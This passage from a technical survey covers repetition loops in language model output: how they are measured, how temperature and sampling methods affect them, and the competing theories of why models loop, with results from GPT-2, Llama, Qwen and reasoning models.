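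*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* found that compression ratios correlated strongly with most n-gram scores in tests on news summaries. The main advantage of compression ratios is speed. Scores that compare every pair of texts would have taken an estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions.

The match lengths found by comparing suffixes, written $\Lambda_t$ for position $t$, can also yield an estimate of entropy, the average amount of new information per word. In text with entropy $H$, theory predicts that $\Lambda_t$ will be about $\log t / H$, so Sima and colleagues estimate

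$$\hat{H} = \left[\operatorname{mean}_t \frac{\Lambda_t + 1}{\log t}\right]^{-1}$$

A lower estimate means more repetition. The estimate leaves out every position where the match runs to the end of the output, because the true length of that match is unknown. If a model loops until it hits the length limit, this excludes nearly every position in the loop. A separate figure covers that case by measuring the share of the output made up of a passage of up to 64 tokens that occurs at least three times in a row.

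Methods that search for matches also depend on how far back they look. The compressor gzip searches only the previous 32 kilobytes, so it would miss a cycle longer than that. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026), which studies prompts designed to trigger endless repetition, reports that a detector comparing only neighbouring tokens could miss cycles of several tokens. For one type of attack, this detector also pointed to a different layer of the network as the place to intervene.

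### Similarity of meaning

Detecting paraphrased loops requires comparing meanings. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One could apply them to the sentences of a single answer and count how often a sentence closely resembles an earlier one. But the sentences of a good proof also resemble one another, because they are all about the same quantities. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tested a score of this kind, BERTScore, for comparing whole summaries. The score barely varied between sources and showed no difference between human and machine text.

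A language model can also be used to judge whether text is repetitive. Ginart and colleagues checked for loops with GPT-4o and with a search for any passage that occurs at least 20 times. A language model judge might recognise a paraphrased loop, but it is also a learned scorer, so its judgements must be compared with those of human readers before it can be used to test whether learned scorers overlook repetition.

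### Agreement with human readers

Few studies make that comparison for any measure. The most relevant is by Lazaridis and colleagues, who had people classify 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. The readers judged 87.8% of the flagged outputs to be loops (precision), and the detector flagged 81.8% of the loops the readers identified (recall). These rates work out to 36 loops found, 8 missed and 5 false alarms. With only 44 loops in the sample, the true recall could easily be as low as 70% or as high as 90%. The outputs also all came from the kind of list-writing task the detector was built for.

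Liu and colleagues compared scores with human ratings of ten chatbots. Distinct-1 had a rank correlation with the ratings of 0.42 on everyday conversations and 0.62 on film subtitles, and adjusting for length raised these to 0.62 and 0.65. This is modest support, because the study covered only ten chatbots and the researchers excluded raters whose scores correlated too weakly with the average. The raters also judged variety across sets of 15 short replies, so the result gives little information about loops within one long answer.

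Sima and colleagues report no human ratings for approximate recurrence, and *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* includes none for compression. General impressions of diversity are unreliable because people tend to confuse diversity with quality. People could probably judge a narrower question more consistently, such as whether a response is stuck repeating itself.

### What to report

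*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends reporting compression ratios, long n-grams shared between outputs, and Self-BLEU, always alongside text length. These measures are suited to detecting similarity between answers. For repetition within an answer, the following measures would be reasonable, each calculated separately for every answer and then averaged.

| Measure | Why include it |
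|---|---|
| Length, and the share of answers that reach the length limit | Ratios are hard to interpret without the length, and many loops end only at the limit |
| Rep-2 and rep-4 at a fixed length, plus the highest rep-4 in any window | The fixed length allows fair comparison, and the highest window reveals a short loop in a long answer |
| Share of answers that end in an exact loop, with the rule stated | It counts models that got stuck, which an average ratio cannot do |
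| Near-repeated 16-word blocks, with digits collapsed | It catches numbered lists and small changes of wording |
| Accuracy, or cross-entropy under a fixed model | It exposes a low repetition rate that comes from incoherent text |
| Human reading of a random sample of flagged and unflagged answers | Flagged answers reveal false alarms, and unflagged ones reveal paraphrased loops |

Code, tables and verse need separate repetition scores from prose, ideally alongside scores for correct human-written examples. A rep-4 of 0.5 is normal for the list of names and ages but would be alarming in an essay.

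## Measurements of repetition at different temperatures

Early measurements, such as those by Welleck and colleagues and by Holtzman and colleagues, mostly compared greedy decoding with human text or with sampling at $T = 1$. These comparisons don't show how repetition changes at temperatures between greedy decoding and $T = 1$, or whether temperature affects repetition directly or only by making text more or less predictable.

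### Repetition and predictability in GPT-2

Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Mirostat*, filled in the range between the endpoints. They generated 200-token texts with the smallest GPT-2 model (117 million parameters) at many settings of top-k, top-p and temperature. For each text $x$ of $N$ tokens they computed the observed cross-entropy, which is the average surprise of the chosen tokens under the unmodified model:

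$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

The text would score 1 bit per token if every token had a probability of one half, and 3 bits if each had a probability of one eighth.

Different samplers fell on roughly the same curve when repetition was plotted against cross-entropy. Raising the temperature or $k$ moved the text along this curve, so texts with the same cross-entropy had about the same amount of repetition, whichever sampler produced them. As cross-entropy rose, repeats of single tokens fell almost linearly but never reached zero, since ordinary prose reuses pronouns and conjunctions. Repeats of longer n-grams had nearly vanished by 2.5 to 3 bits. Sampling from this model without a cut-off gives about 5 bits. The largest GPT-2, with 1.56 billion parameters, repeated slightly less at the same cross-entropy.

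The effect of the same setting could also change as a text grew. With a small $k$ or $p$, cross-entropy fell and the text became more repetitive, while a large $k$ or $p$ made cross-entropy rise and the text become incoherent. The Mirostat sampler corrects this drift by comparing each generated token's surprise with a target and adjusting $k$ for the next token.

Basu and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy controls repetition. But a model usually assigns high probability to its own loops, so a loop lowers the text's cross-entropy whatever started the loop, and this accounts for part of the relationship. The Mirostat runs are better evidence, because the researchers set the target cross-entropy in advance and repetition changed with it. However, the model was small, the texts were short, and the cross-entropy plots used only four texts per setting, all from the same opening.

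### Samplers compared at equal cross-entropy

Sima and colleagues made a similar comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 chat model. They took 200 questions that ask for a simple explanation and generated four answers per question with each method. They blocked the token that ends a reply, so every answer ran to 1,024 tokens. The fixed temperatures ranged from 0.3 to 1.3.

Their results partly agree with the GPT-2 curve. At the same cross-entropy, top-p sampling and locally typical sampling, which prefers tokens whose surprise is close to the average, were no less repetitive than a fixed temperature. Min-p sampling, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one, repeated only slightly less. The researchers' own adaptive-temperature method fell below the curve. At a cross-entropy of about 0.50 nats per token (0.72 bits), 2.0% of the 16-word blocks in its text nearly repeated an earlier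 block, compared with 3.4% for top-p sampling at $p = 0.95$.

One possible reason is that answers vary around the average. Sima and colleagues tuned a single temperature to meet an average cross-entropy target of 0.9 nats. The result was $T = 1.03$, with a standard deviation between prompts of 0.33 nats. With the adaptive method, it was 0.07 nats. A fixed temperature therefore produces some answers that are much more predictable than the average. If most of the repetition is in those answers, the spread alone would raise total repetition.

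The GPT-2 threshold of 2.5 bits does not apply to Llama-3. Fixed-temperature sampling from Llama-3 had a rep-4 of only 0.068 at about 1.0 nats (1.5 bits). Tuned chat models often assign high probability to good sentences, so predictable text is a weaker sign of looping than it was for GPT-2.

### Reasoning models between temperature 0 and 1

Loops are much more common in the long reasoning that reasoning models write out. Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They drew 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0), or 7,200 answers per model. They applied no repetition penalty but kept each model's default top-k and top-p settings.

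All nine models looped at low temperature, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At temperature zero, smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. Among the Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the 1.5-billion-parameter version looped in 76% of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers, OpenThinker3-7B in 10%, and their teacher, QwQ-32B, in 4%.

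Pipis and colleagues attribute the gap between students and teacher to imperfect learning, because a perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than QwQ-32B does. But both students are also much smaller than their teacher, so the comparison can't separate the effect of being a student from the effect of being small. The two explanations are compatible, since a small model may learn imperfectly because it is small.

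Greedy decoding involves no random sampling, so the 20 answers to each problem at temperature zero should be nearly identical. The repetition rates at temperature zero are therefore based on 60 problems rather than 1,200 independent answers. A gap between 30% and 4% is about 18 problems against two or three, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but a gap of a few percentage points between two models could be.

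Models looped more often on harder problems. Within each 15-problem contest paper, Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by a model's accuracy at $T = 0.8$ and took the five easiest and five hardest, for 20 of each across four papers. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. Every other model except Phi-4-reasoning showed the same pattern. The comparison doesn't hold length constant, and harder problems probably also need longer working, which gives a model more opportunities to get stuck.

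At high temperature, where loops had largely disappeared, the OpenThinker students still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B. Raising the temperature to avoid loops may therefore still leave a lot of unproductive text.

### Models without long reasoning

The researchers also tested four instruction-tuned models, which answer without writing out long reasoning. Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct looped very little, although reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct did loop, but less than the corresponding reasoning models.

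Answer length may explain some of this difference. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct could write only about 3,000 tokens, a tenth of the reasoning models' limit, so it had less opportunity to start looping. Even with the lower threshold that Pipis and colleagues set for these models, their rule could not detect a cycle longer than about 330 tokens in a 3,000-token answer.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version of Phi-4-reasoning with a small amount of additional reinforcement learning, looped about as often as Phi-4-reasoning. Because the additional training was light, this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of heavier reinforcement learning.

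### Temperature sweeps do not identify the cause

A temperature sweep keeps the model and prompts the same, so it can show that a higher temperature reduces looping, but not why the model's most likely tokens form a loop. The model may never have learned a difficult step, or its training data may have contained a lot of backtracking and restatement. In either case, loops would appear at low temperature and fade as sampling became more random.

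Comparing released models does not isolate the cause of looping, because they usually differ in size, training data and training method. Pipis and colleagues ran a more controlled test, changing the model while keeping the preceding text and the temperature the same. They took OpenThinker3-1.5B's failed answer to the letter-pairing problem, cut it just before the final loop, and had QwQ-32B continue it with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made substantial progress and did not get stuck, so the text and temperature were not enough to force the loop. The test used only one answer, and the two models still differ in more than one way.

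### Loops at temperature 1

Setting the temperature to 1 does not always prevent loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) collected 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens from each of 16 open models. The prompts were short, neutral openings such as "Actually," or a punctuation mark, given without the chat template, the formatting that normally marks where a user's message ends and the reply begins. The study used a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.9 throughout, so it did not compare sampling settings.

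A text counted as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repeats made up at least 5% of the text. By this rule, 6.8% of the texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek models and 10.3% for Qwen models. In over 96% of the degenerate texts, the repetition continued to the length limit.

The loops also began earlier in DeepSeek's texts, after about 3,000 characters on average, compared with 6,300 for Qwen and 6,900 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. The repeated phrase averaged 250 characters for Qwen and 42 for GPT-OSS, largely because GPT-OSS often repeated formatting, such as the marker for a code block. In both families, over a quarter of the degenerate texts contained polite phrases such as "let me know" or "thank", so some of the loops may have begun where a chatbot would normally have ended its reply.

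These rates do not apply to ordinary chat. With a chat template, the models often responded to the same openings by briefly asking what the user wanted, which left little text in which a loop could develop. Differences between families are also hard to interpret, because each family includes models of different sizes and types.

Top-p sampling at temperature 1 is also less random than one might expect. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded how many tokens each sampler allowed at every step. For ten models writing fiction at $T = 1$, top-p sampling at 0.9 kept a median of two tokens. At 46% of steps it kept only one, which is equivalent to greedy decoding.

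### Why fewer repeats above temperature 1 can mean worse text

Raising the temperature above 1 shifts probability towards unlikely tokens, and a large vocabulary contains many of them. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 at $T = 1$ and 100,000 others share the remaining 0.1 equally. The first token's probability falls to 0.085 at $T = 1.5$ and to 0.009 at $T = 2$. A loop can't continue at such low probabilities because it needs the expected token at almost every step, and an ordinary sentence can't continue either.

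Top-p sampling offers little protection if the software applies the temperature first, as most software does. In this example, it keeps only the first token at $T = 1$ but about 90,000 tokens at $T = 2$, because that many are needed to reach 90% of the probability. The example is invented, but Roush and colleagues measured a similar median for top-p at $T = 2$, also about 90,000 tokens.

They tested the consequences by having the same ten models write 16,000 tokens of fiction with the end-of-text token disabled. They counted a text as looping if, from some point on, at least 80% of its 1,000-token windows had repeats for half or more of their 32-grams. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated passages of about 1,500 tokens from 1 to 10. Each figure in the table comes from 80 texts.

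| Sampler | Texts ending in a loop at T = 1 / 1.5 / 2 | Rating of the opening at T = 1 / 1.5 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cut-off | 41% / 3% / 0% | 4.0 / 1.1 / 1.0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 56% / 0% / 0% | 5.2 / 3.2 / 2.0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 95% / 5% / 0% | 5.2 / 1.5 / 1.0 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 97% / 64% / 9% | 5.2 / 5.3 / 3.8 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 100% / 90% / 71% | 5.2 / 5.2 / 5.1 |

With top-p sampling, the loop rate fell from 95% to zero as the temperature rose from 1 to 2. The rating of the opening also fell, from 5.2 to 1.0, the lowest possible, because the text was nonsense from the first paragraph. The loop rate alone would not have shown this drop in quality.

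The last row of the table shows what happens when the unlikely tokens stay out. Top-nσ keeps every token whose raw score $u_i$ is within $n$ standard deviations of the highest:

$$u_i \ge \max_j u_j - n\,\sigma(u)$$

Dividing all the scores by $T$ shrinks the standard deviation and each token's distance from the top score by the same factor, so temperature changes the tokens' probabilities but not which tokens can be sampled. With this rule, the openings were about as good at $T = 2$ as at $T = 1$, but 71% of the texts still ended in a loop. So under top-p, most of the fall in looping at high temperature came from admitting junk tokens.

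Loops do not account for all the poor writing either. At $T = 1$, the final passages scored about 2.5 with every sampler, whether 41% or all of the texts had ended in a loop. Greedy decoding looped every time, and its final passages also scored 2.5, above the 1.0 that the same judge gave to nonsense.

The order of the sampling steps also matters. In another test, Roush and colleagues chose the allowed tokens at $T = 1$ and then applied the higher temperature, which is the default order in the program llama.cpp. With min-p, the average rating at $T = 3$ was 4.6, compared with 1.1 when the temperature was applied first. A report that gives the temperature but not the sampler and the order of its steps therefore omits much of what determines the text.

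Forcing a model to continue after it would have stopped exaggerates looping. When a smaller group of models could stop naturally and were then instructed to continue, 50% of texts sampled with top-p at $T = 1$ looped, compared with 4% of those sampled with no cut-off. Six newer models, with up to 122 billion parameters, also looped less than the original ten. With forced length at $T = 1$, they looped in 50% to 81% of texts, depending on the sampler.

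No humans checked the quality ratings. A second judge from a different model family ranked the conditions very similarly (rank correlation 0.92), but two language models could share a bias. Results from tasks with objective answers are more convincing.

### Coding agents and mathematics

One such task is SWE-bench Verified, where an agent tries to fix real software problems and succeeds only if its changes pass the project's tests. At $T = 1$, Qwen3.5-9B solved 33 to 37 of 100 problems with every sampler. At $T = 2$, it solved none with top-p or top-k sampling and 51 with top-nσ.

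The failures began with malformed shell commands, where one stray character can make a command unusable. Across three Qwen3.5 models at $T = 1.5$, agents issued an average of 6.6 malformed commands per attempt with top-p, compared with 0.08 with top-nσ. At $T = 2$, the attempts with top-p ended after only 3 to 9 steps. Counting repeated text would probably have revealed few problems in these attempts, because they were too short and garbled to contain long repeats.

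The temperature at which text breaks down depends on the model as well as the sampler. Gemma-4-31B still solved 49% to 55% of a fresh set of problems at $T = 1.5$ with every sampler tested. When it wrote fiction at that temperature, top-p kept a median of one token per step, compared with tens of thousands for some other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit built into Gemma's raw scores keeps its probabilities concentrated, but they did not test this separately.

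Accuracy on mathematics problems can be lower at both extremes of temperature. On 123 recent problems from AIME and a university-run contest, six reasoning models solved 30.6% with greedy decoding. With top-p sampling at 0.95, they solved 42.4% at $T = 0.6$, 37.5% at $T = 1$ and 27.4% at $T = 1.3$. With top-nσ, accuracy stayed between 39.6% and 41.2% at all three temperatures. On this set and a second set of mathematics problems, 50% to 61% of the greedy answers ended in a loop, compared with 3% to 21% of the answers with top-nσ.

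## Theory and controlled experiments on why models loop

To find out why a model's most likely tokens form a loop, researchers have fed models text that already repeats, changed how much repetition models see in training, and trained small models on puzzles in which every possible step is known.

### Each repetition makes the next one more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how a sentence's probability changes as it is repeated. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". Their model had 750 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each one 100 times in a row, and recorded the probability the model gave every token in every copy.

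One earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability kept rising with more copies before levelling off, even for the random strings. Xu and colleagues call this self-reinforcement. They also measured how often the repeated token became the most probable one, since greedy decoding would then continue the loop. This share rose faster and levelled off higher for real sentences than for random strings. Models therefore get stuck more easily on sentences that had a high probability to begin with, and greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences.

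Self-reinforcement also makes raising the temperature less effective at breaking a loop. The table extends the earlier invented example, in which a model chooses between two tokens twenty times in a row, and shows the chance that a loop continues through all twenty choices.

| Probability of continuing the loop at T = 1 | Survival at T = 0.5 | Survival at T = 1 | Survival at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
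| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

A temperature that would almost certainly stop a loop at the start may fail to stop it once it has run for a while. If there were thousands of alternatives instead of one, $T = 2$ would break all of these loops, but it would also break ordinary sentences.

Because the researchers wrote the repetition themselves, the experiment says more about why loops continue than about why they start.

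### A model that remembers one word

An earlier theory tries to explain how loops start. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, studied a Markov model, in which each word depends only on the word before it. Under greedy decoding, such a model must loop unless it reaches the end of the text. Its vocabulary is finite, so some word must eventually recur, and the same words then follow it as before.

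For other ways of sampling, they defined an average repetition probability. Let $B$ be the matrix whose entry $B_{ij}$ is the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$, leaving out the end-of-text token, and let $s$ be the average number of words that can follow a given word. Then

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{s^k}$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of $B^{2k}$ is the probability of being back at the same word after $2k$ steps, which is how long it takes to go twice around a loop of $k$ words. Dividing by $s^k$ accounts for the number of different paths the model could take.

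Fu and colleagues could not say directly how $R$ depends on temperature, so they derived upper limits on $R$. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities in $B$ more even, which lowers one of these limits. Another limit depends on what they call inflow, the total probability with which all other words lead to a given word. A word with high inflow is easy to return to, so they attributed repetition to language itself, where many different words are often followed by the same one. A lower upper limit does not guarantee a lower $R$. However, they also built a Markov model from Wikipedia word counts, and its measured repetition rose and fell with $R$ as they changed the temperature.

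The Markov analysis is hard to extend to models that read the whole preceding text. The proof assumes that at each step the true probabilities differ from $B$ only by independent random noise with mean zero and variance below $1/n$, where $n$ is the vocabulary size. With the paper's vocabulary of about 10,000 tokens, a typical deviation would have to be smaller than one percentage point. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because it steadily raises the probability of the repeated tokens, often by a large amount. The analysis therefore reasonably explains how a model might return to a word, but it can't describe what happens after the text has repeated several times.

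### Repetition in the training data

In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues looked for the cause of looping in the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by rep-2, divided each dataset into six equal parts, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every dataset, models trained on more repetitive text also generated more repetitive text under greedy decoding. Their output was often over ten times as repetitive as their training text.

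Sorting text by repetition probably also sorts it by subject and style, so Li and colleagues ran a second experiment that kept the training text the same. During training, they randomly hid repeated n-grams from the part of the network that uses earlier tokens. The model still had to predict the repeated words but could copy them less often. On Wikipedia text, this reduced the rep-2 of greedy output from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% for human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens reduced it only to 38%. This is good evidence that learning to copy from the preceding text contributes to loops.

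Copying is also useful, which helps explain why models learn it. The treated model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 22 to 28. When the researchers hid earlier occurrences of a repeated word from an ordinary GPT-2, the probability of topic-related words fell noticeably, but that of grammatical words hardly changed. An article about a general will keep using the word "general", and a model that has learned this pattern may extend it to whole sentences.

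The same group tested the inflow theory by merging pairs of words into single tokens, the remedy Fu and colleagues had proposed. Merging every high-inflow pair, which covered 31% of the training words, lowered rep-2 from 47% to 42%. Merging only the high-inflow pairs that also recurred within a text covered 8% of the words and lowered rep-2 to 44%, but merging an equally large random selection of high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from removing repetition, although no version of the remedy helped much.

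Training data still affected repetition in a larger model. Before further training, Llama-2-7B had a rep-2 of 48%. Training it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, reduced this to 15%, while training it on instructions made from Wikipedia text increased it to 54%. The two datasets differ in much more than repetition, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with hidden words.

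### Hard steps and easy steps

Pipis and colleagues, who found small reasoning models looping more than their teachers, explain the first repeat as a failure to learn a difficult step. Their Proposition 3.1 describes a simple case with $n$ equally common situations, each with its own correct action. In every situation, the training data contain the correct action with probability $1-p$ and an easy action, shared by all the situations, with probability $p$. A learner that can't tell the situations apart has to use one set of probabilities for all of them. The best fit to the data is the overall frequency of each action, so the easy action gets $p$ and each correct action gets $(1-p)/n$.

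With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the learner matches the data in giving the easy action a probability of 0.3, but it spreads the remaining 0.7 over five actions. The correct action therefore gets only 0.14, compared with 0.7 in the data, and greedy decoding takes the easy action. If that action leads back to the same situation, as restating a fact often does, the learner repeats it indefinitely.

Sampling breaks the loop by reducing the chance that this learner takes the easy action, from 100% under greedy decoding to 90% at $T = 0.2$, 48% at $T = 0.5$ and 30% at $T = 1$. But at any temperature, only one in five of the other actions it takes is correct.

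Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a puzzle adapted from earlier work by Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan. The model is given a list of connections between numbered nodes. A start node leads to a root, and five separate paths lead from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. The training examples are walks that, at each step, move one node towards the goal with probability 0.7 or jump back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back is easy to learn, and so are all the forward steps except the one at the root, which requires working out which path leads to the goal.

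The researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million parameters from scratch. With paths four steps long, greedy decoding mostly bounced between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, whereas picking a path at random would succeed in 20%. Higher temperatures shortened the loops but raised accuracy only to about 20%, because the training walks contained no wrong turns and the model kept returning to the path it had already chosen. After the researchers added wrong turns to the training walks, accuracy at $T = 1$ rose to 72%.

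With paths two steps long, the model learned the choice at the root and hardly looped at any temperature. The jump back was still just as available, so it does not cause loops on its own. The researchers later found that their code had mishandled the filler tokens in the training examples. They retrained the models and revised some results, including the figures given here, but the main conclusions held.

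A real model shows some evidence of the same mechanism. Pipis and colleagues returned to the letter-pairing problem where OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck and sampled 50 continuations from just before the final loop. At $T = 0.7$, GPT-5 judged that one of the student's continuations contained an insight needed for the solution, compared with 34 of 50 from its teacher, QwQ-32B. At $T = 1$ the counts were 8 and 32. The student found a useful step more often with more randomness, but still far less often than its teacher. The test covered only one problem, and a language model did the marking.

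The Phi-4 reasoning models fit this explanation less well. They looped more on easy problems, often after finding the answer, by repeating that they would now present it in plain text. The transition to the final answer might have been the hard part there, since the mathematics evidently wasn't, but nobody has tested this.

### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the puzzle, each training walk takes one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and, if it is the wrong one, goes back and takes another random pick. A perfect learner would give each path a probability of 0.2. Because these probabilities are equal, even a tiny error in a model's estimates determines which path greedy decoding takes.

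The model's errors mostly stayed the same from one visit to the next, so it tried fewer different paths than it would have if they had varied. On consecutive visits to the root, its first choice was the same 80% of the time and its second choice 60% of the time, whereas independent errors would give about 20%. Copying its own earlier choices can't fully explain this, because greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so that choice never appears in the text. Greedy decoding visited its most popular path nearly 12 times on average and found the goal in only 44% of tests.

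At the higher temperatures tested, the model found the goal about 99% of the time. A small change to the training data also worked. When the training walks favoured untried paths by a margin of 0.1, greedy decoding never revisited a path and always reached the goal. The divisibility problem described earlier, in which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restarting and making the same mistake, may be a case of this, though a single answer isn't enough to tell.

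### Temperature as a stopgap

The two puzzles show when a higher temperature is enough. When the model made only slight errors in choosing a path, its answers at $T = 1$ averaged 29.6 steps, close to a perfect learner's 29.9. When the puzzle had a hard choice at the root and the training walks included wrong turns, the model's answers averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. That model also hit the length limit more often, so its accuracy stayed at 72%, while a perfect learner would almost always have reached the goal.

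Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap. A higher temperature stops the model from taking the same easy step every time, but the correct step is still too unlikely, so the model explores for longer before finding it. The OpenThinker students' longer answers at high temperature fit this account, although they could have other causes, such as a habit of checking results repeatedly.

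### A few looping examples in training

Pipis and colleagues also produced self-reinforcement deliberately. They replaced one in a thousand training walks with a walk that only went back and forth between the start and the root. These looping walks made little difference early in a test, but as the model looped, its probability of jumping back rose towards 1. Without them in training, the probability stayed about the same.

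A perfect predictor would do this too. One trip from the start to the root and back has a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, in an ordinary walk, but is certain in a looping one. The chance that the walk is one of the rare looping ones is therefore 10% after three such trips, 71% after five and 98% after seven. The web pages a model is trained on presumably include some that repeat one line many times, so continuing a long loop may be a correct prediction for such text.

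This can't easily explain everything Xu and colleagues found. Only about 0.02% of sentences in their model's Wikipedia training text repeat the one before, yet the model also reinforced strings of random tokens. A general tendency to copy, like the one that the experiment with hidden words disrupted, seems to explain that better.

### Loops that look the same but start differently

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, asked whether a single mechanism produces all loops. They gave the language model Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and had it continue each one with greedy decoding. The output looped for 82% of the openings. For each loop, they made a second prompt that contained only the repeated passage, written twice, and this always produced the same loop. They could then compare the same loop in two settings, after natural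 text and after a prompt that already contained the repetition.

After natural text, the model gave the loop high probability from the first cycle, but after the copied passage, the loop's probability started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. Two attention heads, components that retrieve information from earlier tokens, supported the loop in both settings, but in natural text they became fully active about two cycles later, once there was something to copy. Other heads mattered in only one setting. Top-p sampling often changed which passage the model repeated after natural text, but after several copies of a passage, the model usually kept repeating that passage.

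The difference in confidence is partly a result of the design. The natural prompts lead up to a passage that the model had chosen as its most likely continuation, so the passage was bound to have a high probability. The same passage without that introduction would be less likely at first. The findings about attention heads are more informative, but the clearest come from a single model, the smallest Pythia (70 million parameters), in which both kinds of loop relied mainly on the same two heads.

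### Is there a critical temperature?

All these explanations allow looping to decrease gradually as the temperature rises. Some physicists instead propose a sharp threshold, like the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) replaced each word in text from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with its part of speech, and measured how strongly proper nouns at different distances were correlated.

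At $T = 0.4$ the correlation levelled off above zero, so distant parts of a text remained related however far apart they were. At $T = 1.6$ it fell quickly. At $T = 1$ it followed a power law, decreasing roughly as distance to the power −0.2, and human text shows power laws too. The researchers then calculated

$$\tau = N \operatorname{Var}(m)$$

where $N$ is the length of the text and $m$ is the share of its words that are proper nouns. Below a temperature of about 1, $\tau$ grew in proportion to $N$, and above it $\tau$ levelled off. Nakaishi and colleagues conclude that a phase transition separates repetitive text from incomprehensible text, and that natural language lies close to it.

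Loops alone would make $\tau$ grow in this way. If each text gets stuck on a different passage, the share of proper nouns differs from text to text, and the variance of that share doesn't shrink as the texts get longer. But a true phase transition is defined for infinitely long texts, and a loop can look permanent just by outlasting the experiment. Suppose a loop continues at each token with probability 0.999 at $T = 1$, and only one other token is possible. At $T = 0.5$ the loop would last about a million tokens on average, far longer than the 1,024 tokens the correlation plots cover.

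Other studies place the change elsewhere. Arnold, Holtorf and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, found one change near $T = 0.02$ and another near 0.5, with the location depending strongly on the prompt. They think the second may be only a gradual crossover, since it also appeared in a model that draws words by overall frequency, regardless of context. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) reports one critical temperature shared by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The studies measure different quantities, so they may not be describing the same change.

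Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, tested whether power laws are good evidence for a critical temperature. They built an artificial language in which a tree of rules produces each text, much as a topic divides into subtopics and then into words. Because they knew the rules, they could calculate the exact probability of every next token and apply any temperature without training a model. Correlations weakened smoothly as the temperature rose, with no plateau at low temperature, and stayed close to a power law throughout.

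The tree explains this because correlation falls by a constant factor with each step through it, but the number of steps between two words grows only with the logarithm of their distance in the text. In a binary tree, two words about 500 tokens apart are some 18 steps apart, so if each step keeps 90% of the correlation, 15% remains. The hierarchy of language can therefore produce a power law at any temperature.

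Kühn and Rosenow say that their result does not rule out a transition in real models. Their language has 16 symbols and a fixed structure, and it involves no trained network, so it lacks the learned habit of copying that probably sustains real loops. Their result does weaken the argument from power laws. Nakaishi and colleagues also point out that their model matches real text best near $T = 1$, but this would be expected without any transition, because training adjusts the probabilities for use at that temperature.

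The untrained model showed no repetitive structure at any temperature. Cycles of two or three words appeared after 128 training steps, so this model learned to repeat itself early in training.

### Where the explanations compete and combine

Neither repetition in the data nor errors in learning is enough to explain looping alone, though they are often presented as rival causes. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped three times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version. Pipis and colleagues treat models within a family as having learned from the same data, so the data can't explain that difference. But more error doesn't always mean more looping. Hiding repeated words during training made GPT-2 worse at predicting text and also made it loop much less. Looping seems to depend on whether the errors make the model more likely to take steps that lead back to earlier text.

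The training data help determine which steps those are. Reasoning models learn from solutions full of restatement and backtracking, so these are easy actions to fall back on when the next step is unclear. Self-reinforcement can then turn a few such steps into a loop, whatever error caused the first one. This account would explain why loops that start in different ways come to rely on some of the same attention heads, although no experiment has yet traced the whole sequence in a large reasoning model.

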